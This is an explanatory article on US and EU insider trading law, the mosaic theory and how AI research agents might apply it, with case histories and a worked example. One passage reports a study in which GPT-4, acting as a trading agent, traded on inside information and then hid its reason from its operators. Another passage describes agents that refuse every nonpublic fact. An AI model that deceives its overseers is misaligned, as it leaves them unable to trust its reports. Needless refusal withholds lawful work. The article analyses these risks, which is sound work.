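# Teaching AI agents to apply legal standards that need judgment: the mosaic theory as a test case

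## Insider trading law, legal standards and AI agents

Under US law, insider trading is the purchase or sale of a security by someone who knows something important and confidential about it and owes another person a duty not to exploit that knowledge. Knowing more than other investors is not in itself an offense. Under the mosaic theory, an analyst may combine public facts with nonpublic facts that are not important enough to count as "material", and trade on the resulting conclusion even if nobody else has reached it. Financial firms have begun to give parts of the analyst's work to AI agents, which are language models that take actions with tools over many steps. These agents have to distinguish the facts they may use from those they may not, without a list to consult. The mosaic theory is therefore a good test of whether AI agents can follow law that requires judgment.

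### The elements of insider trading

Congress has never defined the offense of insider trading. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Insider Trading*, an overview written for legislators, judges worked out its elements case by case, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supplemented them with rules. The judges started from Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a catchall ban on "manipulative or deceptive" devices in securities trading, and from Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under it in 1942. Both texts address fraud without mentioning insider trading, and the offense still requires someone to have deceived someone else.

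The closest thing to an official definition of insider trading is one sentence of a later SEC regulation, Rule 10b5-1 (*Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, eCFR). It covers buying or selling a security on the basis of material nonpublic information about the security or its issuer, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. Because this is fraud, the government must also show scienter, a guilty state of mind that here means an intent to deceive. Willkie's *US Insider Trading Overview*, a law firm's guide, lists scienter among the elements.

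ArentFox Schiff's *When the Theory Does Not Fit*, a law firm's client alert from 2026, gives the usual definitions. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and nonpublic if nobody has released it to the market. A trade is "on the basis of" material nonpublic information (MNPI) if the trader was aware of the information at the time, subject to a few defenses, so having other good reasons to buy rarely helps. A duty of trust or confidence arises from a role, relationship or agreement and forbids someone to use information for their own trading. It may be owed to the company, its shareholders or whoever supplied the information.

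In the same regulation, the SEC left the rest of the law to judicial opinions, so finding out what these words require means reading cases. Volkova (2026) reported in August, in *Reed bill seeks clearer federal insider trading rules*, on a bill from Senator Jack Reed that would add a prohibition on insider trading to the 1934 Act itself.

### Why knowing more is not an offense

The U.S. Supreme Court set the limits of the ban in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Chiarella worked for a financial printer in New York. Companies planning takeovers sent the printer their announcements with the names blanked out or falsified until the final night. Chiarella worked out the targets from other details in the documents, bought their shares, and sold once the bids became public. He made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months, and a jury convicted him.

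The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The trial judge had in effect told the jury that Chiarella owed a duty to everyone in the market, and the majority found no such duty in the statute. Silence is fraud only when one party has a duty to speak, and that duty arises from a specific relationship. Chiarella was a stranger to the people who sold him their shares. The majority added that neither Congress nor the SEC had ever adopted a "parity-of-information rule", under which everybody who trades must have the same information.

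Chief Justice Warren Burger, who would have upheld Chiarella's conviction, gave the best statement of the policy behind this rule. He agreed that parties dealing at arm's length may usually keep what they know to themselves, because this gives them an "incentive for hard work, careful analysis, and astute forecasting". But he would have denied that freedom to anyone who gained the advantage unlawfully. The mosaic theory similarly lets analysts profit from their inferences but not steal the information behind them. Chiarella's conduct is hard to classify because he drew a valuable conclusion from fragments, as a mosaic analyst does, but took the fragments from documents that his employer's clients had sent in confidence. The majority did not decide whether he had defrauded those clients, because the trial judge had never put that question to the jury.

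### Whose trust the trader breaks

The classical theory covers the oldest type of case, in which a corporate insider trades shares of his own company. The SEC held in *Cady, Roberts* (1961) that an insider must either disclose what he knows or abstain from trading. An insider who trades without disclosing deceives the company's shareholders, whose interests he is obliged to put before his own.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended insider trading liability to outsiders in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), which answered the question left open in Chiarella's case. O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, was considering a bid for the Pillsbury Company. He did no work on the deal, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when the client announced its offer. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he did owe loyalty to his firm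 and its client, and the Court held that secretly trading on their information defrauded them. Under this misappropriation theory, the trader breaches a duty to the source of the information. The Court accepted the odd consequence that O'Hagan would have deceived nobody, and so would not have violated Section 10(b), if he had told the firm and the client that he planned to trade.

Both theories require a breach of duty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* confirms. Takeover bids are an exception, because SEC Rule 14e-3 restricts trading on confidential news of a tender offer whether or not the trader has breached a duty.

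Liability for insider trading can extend from the insider who gives a tip to the people who receive it. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), an insider who passes on confidential information breaches a duty if he benefits personally from doing so, and a recipient who knows of the breach takes on the duty. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Court applied this rule to a man who received tips second-hand. Maher Kara, an investment banker at Citigroup, told his brother Michael about coming mergers. Michael told Bassam Salman, Maher's brother-in-law, whose trades made more than $1.5 million. Salman argued that Maher had received no money or property for the tips. The Court held unanimously that a gift of information to a relative who will trade on it is enough of a personal benefit.

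Liability also depends on what the trader knew about the source. In *United States v. Newman* (2014), an appeals court reversed the convictions of two portfolio managers who were several steps removed from the insiders, partly because prosecutors had no evidence that the two knew where the information came from. The Supreme Court later rejected part of that court's reasoning about personal benefit but left its ruling on knowledge in place. The same sentence in two emails can therefore have a different legal status for an analyst, human or AI, because of something that happened earlier between people the analyst has never met.

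### Rules and standards

A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix in advance, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. A standard is a legal command whose content someone settles only when applying it to the facts, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care. A driver who passes a school at 28 miles an hour on sheet ice has kept the rule but very likely broken the standard. A police officer can enforce the speed limit with a radar gun, but enforcing the standard requires knowing about the ice and the school and judging whether the driver took reasonable care.

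Insider trading law contains both rules and standards. Despite its name, most of what Rule 10b-5 requires is a standard, while parts of Rule 10b5-1 are pure rules. Rule 10b5-1 protects a company director who trades under a written plan adopted before learning any MNPI, provided that the first trade comes after a cooling-off period. The period ends ninety days after the plan's adoption or two business days after the company reports its results for that quarter, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. A spreadsheet could apply that test, but the director must also have acted in good faith, which a spreadsheet can't assess.

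The mosaic theory is a standard. Nobody has drawn up a list of permitted facts, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because a fact's status depends on its context. Suppose an analyst who follows a clothing chain hears from a store manager that a new coat sold out in two days. If the chain has 900 stores, the remark is a small piece of the mosaic. If the head of merchandising says the same thing about all 900 stores, it may well be material. If the analyst hears it in a presentation covered by a confidentiality agreement, the analyst may not trade on it. If the company published the figure in a press release the evening before, anyone may use it.

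Real disputes can also depend on a single circumstance. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers found examples in prediction markets, where people bet on events and where federal authorities have begun to apply the misappropriation theory. Campaign staff reportedly compare an unreleased internal poll with the market's odds and bet before the poll comes out. Whether such a bet is unlawful may depend entirely on whether an employment agreement, a campaign handbook or the platform's terms created a duty not to use the poll.

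Defendants have complained that law this open gives them no fair warning. The U.S. Supreme Court had some sympathy in Chiarella's case, and warned that a still broader ban proposed by one of the dissenters would raise that problem. Salman made a similar complaint about the test for gifts, but the Court rejected it, finding the principle clear and the case easy. A standard can be easy to apply in many cases and still be hard to apply when the facts support different conclusions and competent lawyers may disagree.

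### What an AI agent is

*Artificial Insider*, a 2026 note by Manabat, a Georgetown law student, outlines the stages of training for the language model at the center of an AI agent. In pretraining, the model learns statistical patterns from an enormous quantity of text by predicting the next word. Developers then tune it on a much smaller set of sample requests and good responses. People also judge its outputs, a second model learns to predict which responses they prefer, and the developers use the second model's scores to adjust the first. Training gives the model broad general knowledge and behavioral tendencies, but not knowledge of new information, such as the emails a firm received that morning.

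That sort of information reaches the model through its context, the text it has to work with at a given step: the firm's instructions, the task, the documents it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. Tools are the functions it can call, such as a search engine, a file reader or an order system. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the context and writes a request, for instance to open a company filing. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model then chooses its next step. The loop runs until the task is done or the agent escalates, which means passing a decision to a human reviewer instead of acting on it. A firm can therefore influence an agent by training it differently, changing what it reads, or taking tools away. For example, an agent without access to the order system cannot place a trade, even if it concludes that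 it should.

An AI agent on an equity research team might start before the market opens by reading the overnight news and the latest company filings. It updates a revenue forecast, reads an earnings call transcript, summarizes a colleague's notes of a conversation with a supplier's former employee, and drafts a memo that recommends buying or selling. In some setups it also places the order. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, reports weekly time savings of more than 20 percent on AI-assisted tasks, though the figure comes from an AI vendor's customer page that Manabat cites. The legal difficulty starts with what the agent reads, because a press release and a confidential note both enter the context as plain text. Unless each carries its provenance (the record of where a fact came from, when, through whom and under what restrictions), the model may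 have little basis for telling them apart.

Manabat found no insider trading statute or SEC rule written specifically for AI. The general law applies, and the firm and its staff face the penalties because an AI system cannot go to prison or pay a fine.

### Competence, compliance and checking

A firm deciding whether to trust an AI agent to apply insider trading law needs to know whether the agent is competent, whether it complies, and whether anyone can check. People often confuse these questions and can easily mistake favorable evidence on one for favorable evidence on the others.

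Competence is the ability to work out what the standard requires in a given case. In the coat example, a competent agent would see that the speaker's position and the confidentiality agreement matter and that the coat's color does not. Written test cases can measure competence fairly directly.

Compliance depends on how the agent acts once it has judged what is lawful, including when the lawful choice puts it at a disadvantage. Manabat recounts a 2024 study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a trading agent under pressure. The model traded on inside information and then deceived its operators about it. Because it hid its reason for the trade, it had probably registered that the reason was a problem, so teaching it more securities law might not have changed much. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the experiment is better evidence that a model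 can know a rule and still break it than of how often current models do so.

An agent can also be too cautious. If it refuses to use any nonpublic fact, it will never break the ban, and a firm that counted only violations would give it a perfect score. But it would also miss much of the lawful analysis that the mosaic theory protects. Each harmless fact it treats as forbidden is a false positive, and these errors don't show up in a record of its trades.

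It is hard to check whether a trade was lawful because lawful and unlawful trades can look the same from outside. Prediction-market platforms reportedly flag customers who win too consistently, a method borrowed from sports betting, but ArentFox Schiff notes that this cannot reliably separate an insider from a skilled analyst or a lucky bettor. Securities regulators do better because they can use trading records and maps of relationships to find out who had access to what information. A firm using an AI agent can go further by logging every document the model opened before it recommended a trade. The log will show whether a confidential note was in the context, but not whether the note influenced the recommendation. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of that, as the GPT-4 experiment showed.

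## What the mosaic theory allows

Judges developed the mosaic theory in the 1970s, in disputes over what company executives could tell securities analysts in private. The SEC and the analysts' professional body later included it in their guidance, but no statute mentions it. To rely on the theory, an analyst must judge each fact separately before combining it with others.

### Two companies that talked to analysts

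In early 1972 the optical manufacturer Bausch & Lomb had a new soft contact lens, but reports of contaminated lenses and new competitors had driven its shares from a January peak of $194.75 to $145 by March 10. Analysts wanted to question the chairman, Daniel Schuman, whom they considered cautious and a poor source. On March 15 and 16 he told several of them that lens sales seemed to have flattened and that two new products would not be ready that quarter, but he would not comment on their earnings estimates. Then a rumor spread that the company had leaked an earnings forecast of $0.60 a share. Schuman, very upset, telephoned one of the analysts to correct it and revealed the company's own estimate, settling on a range of $0.65 to $0.75.

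The SEC sued, arguing that almost everything Schuman had told the analysts was material. In *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Bausch & Lomb, Inc* (S.D.N.Y. 1976), Judge Robert Ward of the federal trial court in Manhattan went through the statements one by one and found that only the earnings range was material. The company had expected the two delayed products to bring in about $1 million in a quarter with total sales of nearly $43 million, and the analysts already knew that lens sales were slowing. Drawing on speeches by SEC officials, Ward described an acceptable conversation as one that yields "pieces of a jigsaw puzzle", which a skilled analyst can use but an ordinary investor would find insignificant. Four days later, the law firm Wachtell Lipton told clients in a memo, *Discussions With Securities Analysts* (1976), that the decision had approved the "mosaic" theory.

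The SEC lost again on appeal in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Bausch & Lomb Incorporated* (1977). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, had some sympathy for executives and compared their meetings with analysts to "a fencing match conducted on a tightrope". The SEC had inferred that everything Schuman disclosed must have been material because the shares fell nearly 12 points on March 16, on record volume. The judges found other causes, including one investor's sale of 100,000 shares, almost a third of the day's volume, because of news about a competitor. The analysts had also reacted in opposite ways to much the same conversation, with one firm buying 850 shares and another selling 72,000.

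Three years later, in *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers, Inc.* (1980), the same court, the Second Circuit, had to classify two conversations held a week apart. Liggett sold cigarettes, J&B Scotch and Alpo dog food, and its earnings were falling faster than the public knew. On July 10, 1972, an analyst named Peter Barry suggested to a company spokesman that Scotch sales were slowing and that a new competitor was hurting Alpo. The spokesman confirmed both points and mentioned that the company would issue a preliminary earnings statement in a week or so. Barry had never known it to issue one, and deduced that the figures would be worse than expected. On July 17, another analyst, Robert Cummins, asked the chief financial officer whether there was a good possibility that earnings would be down. The officer grudgingly said yes and warned him that the answer was confidential.

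The court held that the July 17 conversation contained a material tip and that the July 10 conversation did not. Both analysts came away expecting roughly the same thing, but Barry had worked it out from small pieces of information, while Cummins had heard it from the officer who knew. The court explained that a skilled analyst may "piece seemingly inconsequential data together with public information into a mosaic", and that the mosaic may itself reveal material nonpublic information. The sentence appears in *Abandoning the 'Mosaic Theory'*, a 2014 law review note by Davidowitz, a critic of the doctrine.

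### Access to insiders and Regulation FD

The U.S. Supreme Court gave analysts a different kind of protection in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), which made a tip's legality depend on whether the insider benefits personally. A former officer of Equity Funding told Raymond Dirks, an insurance company analyst, that the company had vastly overstated its assets, and several employees confirmed it. Dirks urged the *Wall Street Journal* to publish the story, without success, and meanwhile discussed his findings with clients and investors. Five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding's securities before the fraud became public. The SEC censured Dirks, but the Court cleared him.

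Dirks escaped liability because the employees had not breached their duty in talking to him, not because of the mosaic theory. Their news, that an insurer had invented much of its balance sheet, was plainly material. Analysts cite the decision for its remarks about their work. The Court observed that they commonly "ferret out and analyze information" by questioning insiders, and worried that a general duty on everyone who receives inside information would inhibit them. It also accepted that information gathered this way cannot reach every shareholder at the same time.

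An executive could therefore give favored analysts early warning of the company's earnings, seemingly without anyone breaking the law, as long as the executive gained nothing by it. The SEC closed this gap when it adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), after receiving nearly 6,000 comment letters, most of them from individual investors. In a footnote, the SEC acknowledged that many people had read *Dirks* as protecting such disclosures. Under the regulation, a company that intentionally gives market professionals a material fact must give it to the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company has 24 hours or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later, to make the fact public. These duties apply to the company, and the analyst's liability still depends on insider trading law.

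The SEC deliberately preserved the mosaic theory. A company may give an analyst a non-material fact even if, "unbeknownst to the issuer", that fact completes a mosaic that is material as a whole. Materiality depends on the reasonable investor, so a fact does not become material because one unusually good analyst sees its significance. But a company may not disclose a material fact to an analyst by breaking it into pieces. Suppose an executive declines to disclose the quarter's sales but answers, region by region, whether each one beat last year. Each answer might look minor, but together they give the analyst much the same information that the executive declined to disclose.

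Several commenters asked for a bright-line test or a closed list of material facts. The SEC refused, quoting the Supreme Court's view that any such line would include too much or too little. It instead listed subjects to review carefully, including earnings, mergers and the loss of a contract, and stressed that no item on the list is automatically material. The SEC was stricter about earnings than the official speeches Judge Ward had cited, which approved of executives responding to an analyst's "ball park" estimate. Now an executive who privately confirms that earnings will match the forecasts has probably violated Regulation FD.

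The CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts, gives the fullest statement of what the theory allows in *Standard II(A) Material Nonpublic Information* (2024). Under the standard, analysts may act on a mosaic conclusion even if it would have been material inside information had the company told them directly. In one permitted example, an analyst named Teja reads furniture makers' accounts, visits their operations and asks designers and retailers what is selling. Teja decides that one company's expensive new designs have gone out of fashion, predicts a sharp drop in its earnings and issues a sell recommendation. In another example, a finance director tells Levenson and the company's ten other largest shareholders that the workforce will strike next Friday. Levenson may not use that information, because sharing it at a meeting of large shareholders does not make it public.

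The CFA standard is stricter than US law in one respect, because it forbids members to act on material nonpublic information, or cause others to act on it, whether or not anyone breached a duty. The Supreme Court ruled that Dirks was free to speak to his clients, but doing so would probably have violated the CFA standard.

### The test, applied to each fact

These texts can be turned into a procedure that an analyst or an AI agent could follow. For each fact, before combining it with any other:

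1. Ask whether it is public. A fact is public if the company has released it to investors generally or if anyone could observe it. Public facts are free to use.
2. If it is nonpublic, ask whether it is material on its own, given everything investors already know. If it is, stop and escalate. Leaving the fact out of the analysis is not enough, because the firm is now aware of it.
3. If it is not material, ask how the firm got it and on what terms. Exclude it if someone broke a confidence to provide it or if a contract forbids this use.
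4. Ask whether it is one piece of a larger fact that an insider is passing on bit by bit. If so, judge the pieces together.
5. Combine the facts that remain, keep a record of them, and trade on the conclusion if it is good enough.

Bondi and Wheatley (2023), in *The Law of Insider Trading*, treat information as public if an investor can learn it by observation, such as by counting trucks from a public road as they leave a warehouse. They also explain that how a firm obtained its facts matters even when each one is trivial, because if a trader knowingly collects the fragments through breaches of duty, a court may treat them as one material whole, especially if they all come from a single source.

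The procedure simplifies the law in one place. US law sometimes permits trading on a material nonpublic fact because nobody breached a duty, as the *Dirks* case shows. That exception depends on an insider's motives, which an agent usually cannot establish from a file, so escalation is the sensible default.

The order of the steps also matters. If an agent combined its facts first and then asked whether the result was material and nonpublic, it would reject nearly every useful analysis, because a conclusion that justifies a trade is one a reasonable investor would want to know. Better research would lead to more of these false positives.

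Lawyers who advise funds are more cautious than the doctrine requires. Proskauer's *Hedge Fund Trading Guide* (2024) gives an example of a mosaic piece in which an employee photographs a chief executive in an Abu Dhabi baseball cap, lending some support to a rumored deal with an oil company there. But the firm warns that courts judge materiality in hindsight, after the trade has made money, and it often advises clients not to trade on the conclusion that a particular nonpublic fact is immaterial. A client interested enough to ask about a fact may think it matters. This advice is reasonable for a single striking fact, but a fund that followed it for every nonpublic fact could not use the mosaic theory.

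### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent covers Larkfield, a fictional retailer that has told investors to expect sales growth of 2 percent this quarter. Before the results come out, the agent gathers three estimates of the actual growth, one from a data vendor's sample of card payments, one from satellite counts of cars parked at the stores, and one from suppliers' remarks about their orders. Each has a standard error, which measures how far off such an estimate typically is.

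| Source | Estimated growth | Standard error (points) | Gap from guidance, in standard errors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 7% | 3 | 1.7 | 55% |
| Satellite counts | 6% | 4 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Supplier remarks | 9% | 6 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Combined | 7.0% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 100% |

The agent first judges each fact separately, and all three pass. The cars are in plain view, so counting them is like watching trucks from the road. The card data are the closest call, and they are nonpublic because only the vendor's customers receive them. Still, a noisy sample that could easily be off by 3 points would probably not change a reasonable investor's view much by itself, and in this example the vendor's license allows investment use. The suppliers' statements are vaguer, and the suppliers are describing their own business, which they haven't promised to keep confidential.

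Next, the agent combines the estimates. The usual method weights each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. Here the precisions are 1/9, 1/16 and 1/36, which add up to about 0.201. The card payment estimate accounts for 0.111 of that total, so it gets 55 percent of the weight. The weighted average is 7.0 percent. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of 0.201, or 2.2 points.

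The combined estimate is therefore 5 points above the company's guidance, a gap of 2.2 standard errors. If Larkfield's sales had grown by 2 percent, chance would produce an estimate this high about once in 80 tries. The card data, the best single source, show a gap of only 1.7 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 20. Analysts often want a gap of 2 standard errors before they take a result seriously, and none of the three sources reaches that alone.

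This arithmetic assumes that the three errors are independent, but all three sources might, for instance, overrepresent large suburban stores. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the same weights would give a standard error of 3.1 points and a gap of 1.6, slightly worse than the card data alone. An agent that ignored such correlation would overstate its case, which is poor analysis but lawful.

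Now suppose an employee in Larkfield's finance department, as a favor, sends a friend on the research team the actual growth figure, 6.8 percent, and the friend saves the message in the agent's folder. If the leaked figure has a standard error of perhaps 0.1 points, to allow for rounding, its precision is 100, against 0.2 for all the other evidence combined, so it would get 99.8 percent of the weight. The estimate would hardly move, from 7.0 to 6.8 percent, but almost all the uncertainty would disappear.

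Once the firm has the leak, it can no longer buy. Actual sales figures that are far above guidance and not yet reported are material and nonpublic, and the employee broke a duty by giving them to a friend who was likely to use them. The firm cannot fix this by deleting the leaked figure and returning to its 7.0 percent, because under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1 it is enough that the firm is aware of the leak when it buys. Some courts require proof that the trader used the information, while others treat knowing possession as sufficient, according to *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a law firm's note on AI tools by Michael, Griswold and colleagues.

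In a court that requires proof that the firm used the leaked information, the firm's best evidence would be a memo, dated before the leak, that recommended the purchase. The CFA Institute tells analysts to save and document all their research for this reason. If an analyst receives material nonpublic information and the company will not publish it, the institute advises telling only supervisors and compliance staff and leaving existing recommendations unchanged. The leak does not affect any Larkfield shares the firm bought the day before, and the firm can generally keep them, since the offense requires a purchase or sale. It can buy again once Larkfield has published its results, but by then the research will have lost most of its value.

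### How the defense failed in court

Raj Rajaratnam, the founder of the hedge fund Galleon, relied on the mosaic theory at his trial in 2011. His lawyers argued that his trades came from Galleon's research. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison. Investigators had tapped his telephone, so the jurors did not have to infer his sources from his trading records. In September 2008, for example, Rajat Gupta, a director of Goldman Sachs, called Rajaratnam right after the board had approved a $5 billion investment by Berkshire Hathaway. Galleon bought Goldman shares minutes before the market closed. Whatever research Galleon had on the bank, the news from that call was material and nonpublic by itself, like the leak from Larkfield's finance department.

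Davidowitz points out that Gupta and Doug Whitman, another fund manager, also tried the mosaic defense before juries and lost. Davidowitz sees these defeats as a sign that the theory is eroding. The verdicts are weak evidence of that, because prosecutors relied on tips that were material in themselves, which the theory has never covered. Bondi and Wheatley, writing nine years later, still list the mosaic theory as a possible defense, particularly for an investor who may have received a tip inadvertently.

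Davidowitz has a better argument about where analysts get their information. Many of the fragments come from employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, so an analyst who collects them may be inviting a breach each time. Davidowitz concludes that the theory as practiced is illegal under *Dirks*. That goes too far, since liability under *Dirks* also requires a material fact and a personal benefit to the insider. But the resulting advice to rely on investor relations officers and other legitimate sources is sound, and it is consistent with the doctrine, though not a substitute for it.

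Expert networks showed how quickly that supply can go wrong. These firms charge a fee to connect investors with people who know an industry from the inside, such as doctors for a fund that invests in drug companies. In November 2010, federal agents arrested Don Chu, who worked for the network Primary Global Research. According to a press summary from the time, *New York Litigation Attorney Stuart Slotnick Discusses Insider Trading Case on Bloomberg*, the FBI accused Chu of helping employees of Broadcom and Sierra Wireless pass inside financial data to the network's clients. Chu later pleaded guilty.

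Paying an expert is lawful, and the CFA Institute permits it. But an expert who still works for the company being researched may know its current sales, and the client is paying for useful answers. Expert networks often have both sides sign agreements not to exchange material nonpublic information. If the expert discloses such information anyway, the CFA standard still bars the analyst from acting on it until it becomes public. An AI agent that reads transcripts of expert calls therefore has to judge the content of each call, even if the expert says at the start that nothing in it is confidential.

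### Research under European law

Dirks escaped liability because there was no breach of duty, but European law does not require one. As Proskauer explains, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits trading on material nonpublic information if the trader knows, or has reason to know, that it is nonpublic. An investor who overheard two executives discussing a merger on a train might be free to trade in the United States, but not in the EU. The regulation also covers any security listed on an EU market, so it can apply to a trade in New York if the company has a second listing in Paris, for example. Proskauer knew of no case in which a regulator had applied it to such a trade.

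The regulation protects research more narrowly than the American texts do. Its preamble provides that research and estimates based on publicly available data are not in themselves inside information, and that trading on them is not in itself a misuse. It does not extend this protection to research that includes nonpublic fragments. But a fragment too vague or too minor to affect the price significantly is not inside information, so much of an American analyst's mosaic would probably still be lawful to use. Larkfield's card data would be doubtful, because they are available only to customers and a European regulator need not show that anyone broke a confidence.

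Unpublished research can also become inside information in Europe. The preamble's examples are a report that the market routinely expects to be published and that helps to set prices, and the views of a recognized commentator. Someone who trades ahead of such a report has to consider its likely effect. The CFA Institute also accepts that a well-known analyst's recommendation may be material, but it holds that the analyst has no obligation to make the work public, and that other investors can do the research themselves or become clients.

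### Thousands of fragments

All of this law assumes a human analyst who reads reports and makes phone calls. The SEC attributed a good mosaic to "some combination of persistence, knowledge, and insight". Each night, an AI agent can compare every supplier's remark with every job ad and shipping record for every company in an industry. Michael and colleagues assume that the mosaic theory applies to this work, and note that language models can amplify it by finding patterns across large, dissimilar data sets. They also report that no published case has yet addressed insider trading by or through an AI model, so whether the theory applies is still an open question.

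There is a good case that the doctrine should still hold when a machine does the analysis. Its test concerns the inputs, and a fact that is immaterial when a person reads it is also immaterial when a machine does. The SEC judges materiality by the standard of a reasonable investor, so a fragment isn't material just because a clever reader profited from it. The Supreme Court has also refused to require that traders have equal information, and its concern for a healthy market applies to machine research if that research makes prices more accurate. A limit on machines would also be hard to define, because analysts have used statistical software for decades. It may even be easier to check which facts an agent used, because software can record everything it reads, while a human analyst will forget most of it.

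The argument against protecting a fund that combines 400 data feeds starts from the SEC's reason for protecting analysts. The SEC contrasted advantages that come from "skill, acumen, or diligence" with advantages that come from access. A fund that can afford the feeds and the computing power to combine them has bought something like access, and other investors cannot match it by working harder. The reply is that the feeds are for sale to anyone, while a telephone call from a Goldman Sachs director is not. That answers the legal objection fairly well, though it may not satisfy investors who cannot afford the feeds.

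A more difficult objection is that many immaterial remarks can be averaged into an accurate estimate. Suppose that an agent collects casual remarks from 1,000 Larkfield store managers. As a guide to the whole company's growth, each remark has a standard error of 30 points, so nobody would trade on one of them. If the errors are independent, averaging the remarks divides the standard error by the square root of 1,000, reducing it to 0.95 points. The agent would know Larkfield's sales nearly as well as the finance department does, without using any material fact. Davidowitz quotes the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin making a similar point about Gap, that one store's sales are immaterial but figures from enough stores might be "something closer to material information".

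In practice the gain from scale is smaller, because real fragments share biases. If the managers' errors had a correlation of only 0.01, the standard error of the average would be 3.1 points, slightly worse than the card data alone. Existing law does take account of aggregation. The SEC forbids a company to split a material fact, and Bondi and Wheatley expect courts to add up fragments that a trader obtained improperly. But both limits depend on how the fragments reached the analyst. If 1,000 managers each speak freely, within what their employer allows, neither applies, and the trade looks lawful under the present texts. Preventing that result would require a new rule about quantity, which no court or regulator in this line of authority has proposed.

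The doctrine may come to permit less even if nobody amends it. A fact is immaterial when a reasonable investor would not see its significance, and if ordinary investors come to use capable agents, they will miss less. Some fragments that only a specialist could interpret in 1980 would then become material. Regulation FD's phrase "unbeknownst to the issuer" will also be harder to rely on, because an investor relations officer who knows that clients' agents compare each answer with thousands of earlier ones has a fair idea of what a small, precise answer will reveal.

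For a firm, the more immediate problem with scale is screening individual facts. Michael and colleagues warn that the mosaic may be a problem if even one piece is both nonpublic and material. Suppose one nonpublic fragment in 1,000 is material and the agent catches 95 percent of those. An analyst who reviews 50 fragments with the same accuracy has about a 0.25 percent chance of missing a material one. An agent that reviews 5,000 has about a 22 percent chance.

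## Where a fact came from and who may use it

Before an agent weighs the importance of each fact, it has to determine whether the fact is public and whether someone broke a confidence by passing it on. The wording of the fact rarely shows either, so the agent has to rely on where the fact came from.

### How a fact becomes public

A fact becomes public when it reaches investors broadly, which may be some time after the company announces it. Manabat quotes the 1968 Texas Gulf Sulphur case for the duty to disclose "to the investing public". In that case, a director called his broker minutes after the company told reporters about a large ore discovery. The Second Circuit held that he should have waited until he could expect the news to appear on the Dow Jones wire.

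News now reaches prices within minutes, so the wait is shorter, but an agent still needs to know when the text was released. Software handles timing well because the test is close to a rule. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested AI trading agents on past events and gave them only what was public before each decision. An audit of the saved inputs found nothing with a publication time after the decision.

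Rumors are harder to judge. One defendant in *United States v. Teicher* (1993, available on Justia) was Ross Frankel, who worked at the investment bank Drexel and bought options on American Brands in March 1986. A colleague had passed him news of a possible bid, which came from the law firm advising the bidder. Frankel testified that he had heard only a "rumor" with no source attached, and he pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* had printed a takeover rumor on the day of his second purchase. The jury convicted him even though the trial judge had told them that trading on rumors and gossip is not deceptive.

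A takeover story is worth far more from the bidder's own lawyers than from a newspaper, so the source is part of the nonpublic information. Language models often summarize what they read, and a summary can easily turn "the bidder's lawyers say" into "market talk suggests". The fact then looks harmless to the next reader, although its legal status has not changed.

### How a duty reaches the trader

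A duty of trust or confidence can pass along a longer chain than the one in Salman's case. A Department of Justice brief describes a case in which a man named Ihne stole confidential information from his law firm and its clients. He gave it to Stivaletti, who enlisted Musella to buy shares, and Musella passed it to another trader. The court found that this last trader had the guilty state of mind the law requires. The test was whether he knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that he was trading on misappropriated information.

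Recklessness matters for firms that use agents. Michael and colleagues expect regulators to ask what the people around a model knew, because this doesn't require attributing intent to the model. A firm may be at risk if its employees know, or consciously avoid knowing, that the model can use MNPI in breach of a duty. This applies to employees who load the data as well as those who trade. A firm that built its data pipeline to drop source labels would therefore gain little protection from not knowing the sources, and the design itself might look like conscious avoidance.

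### Contracts, licenses and the App Annie case

Many restricted facts are not secret. For example, hundreds of subscribers may have access to a data set that their license lets them use only for marketing. Michael and colleagues list nondisclosure agreements, vendor terms, data licenses and joint-venture documents as sources of such limits, and they warn that a nondisclosure agreement may forbid using deal information for any financial benefit. Such a term would cover trades in companies other than the one that supplied the information. Breaking a license is not automatically insider trading, which also requires a material fact and deception. But the supplier can sue over the contract whether or not the SEC acts, so an agent has to check the terms even when the fact is not material.

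The terms help only if everyone who handled the data earlier has kept to them. App Annie sold data on how mobile apps were performing. App companies gave it access to their confidential figures in return for a free tool to track their own downloads and revenue. Its terms of service allowed it to use those figures only in aggregated, anonymized form, as input to a statistical model. It then sold the model's estimates to subscribers, including more than 100 trading firms.

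The SEC's *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021) describes how the company used real app figures to adjust its estimates between late 2014 and mid-2018. Engineers in Beijing looked up the real figures for the apps that mattered most to the highest-paying subscribers and moved the estimates closer to those figures by hand. In 2016 the chief data scientist proposed a better model, but Schmitt, the chief executive, thought it too slow and expensive. He instead approved "error-halving", which the chief data scientist refused to help build. Whenever an estimate was too far from the real figure, software cut the difference in half. If an app had 10 million downloads and the model had estimated 14 million, subscribers would see 12 million.

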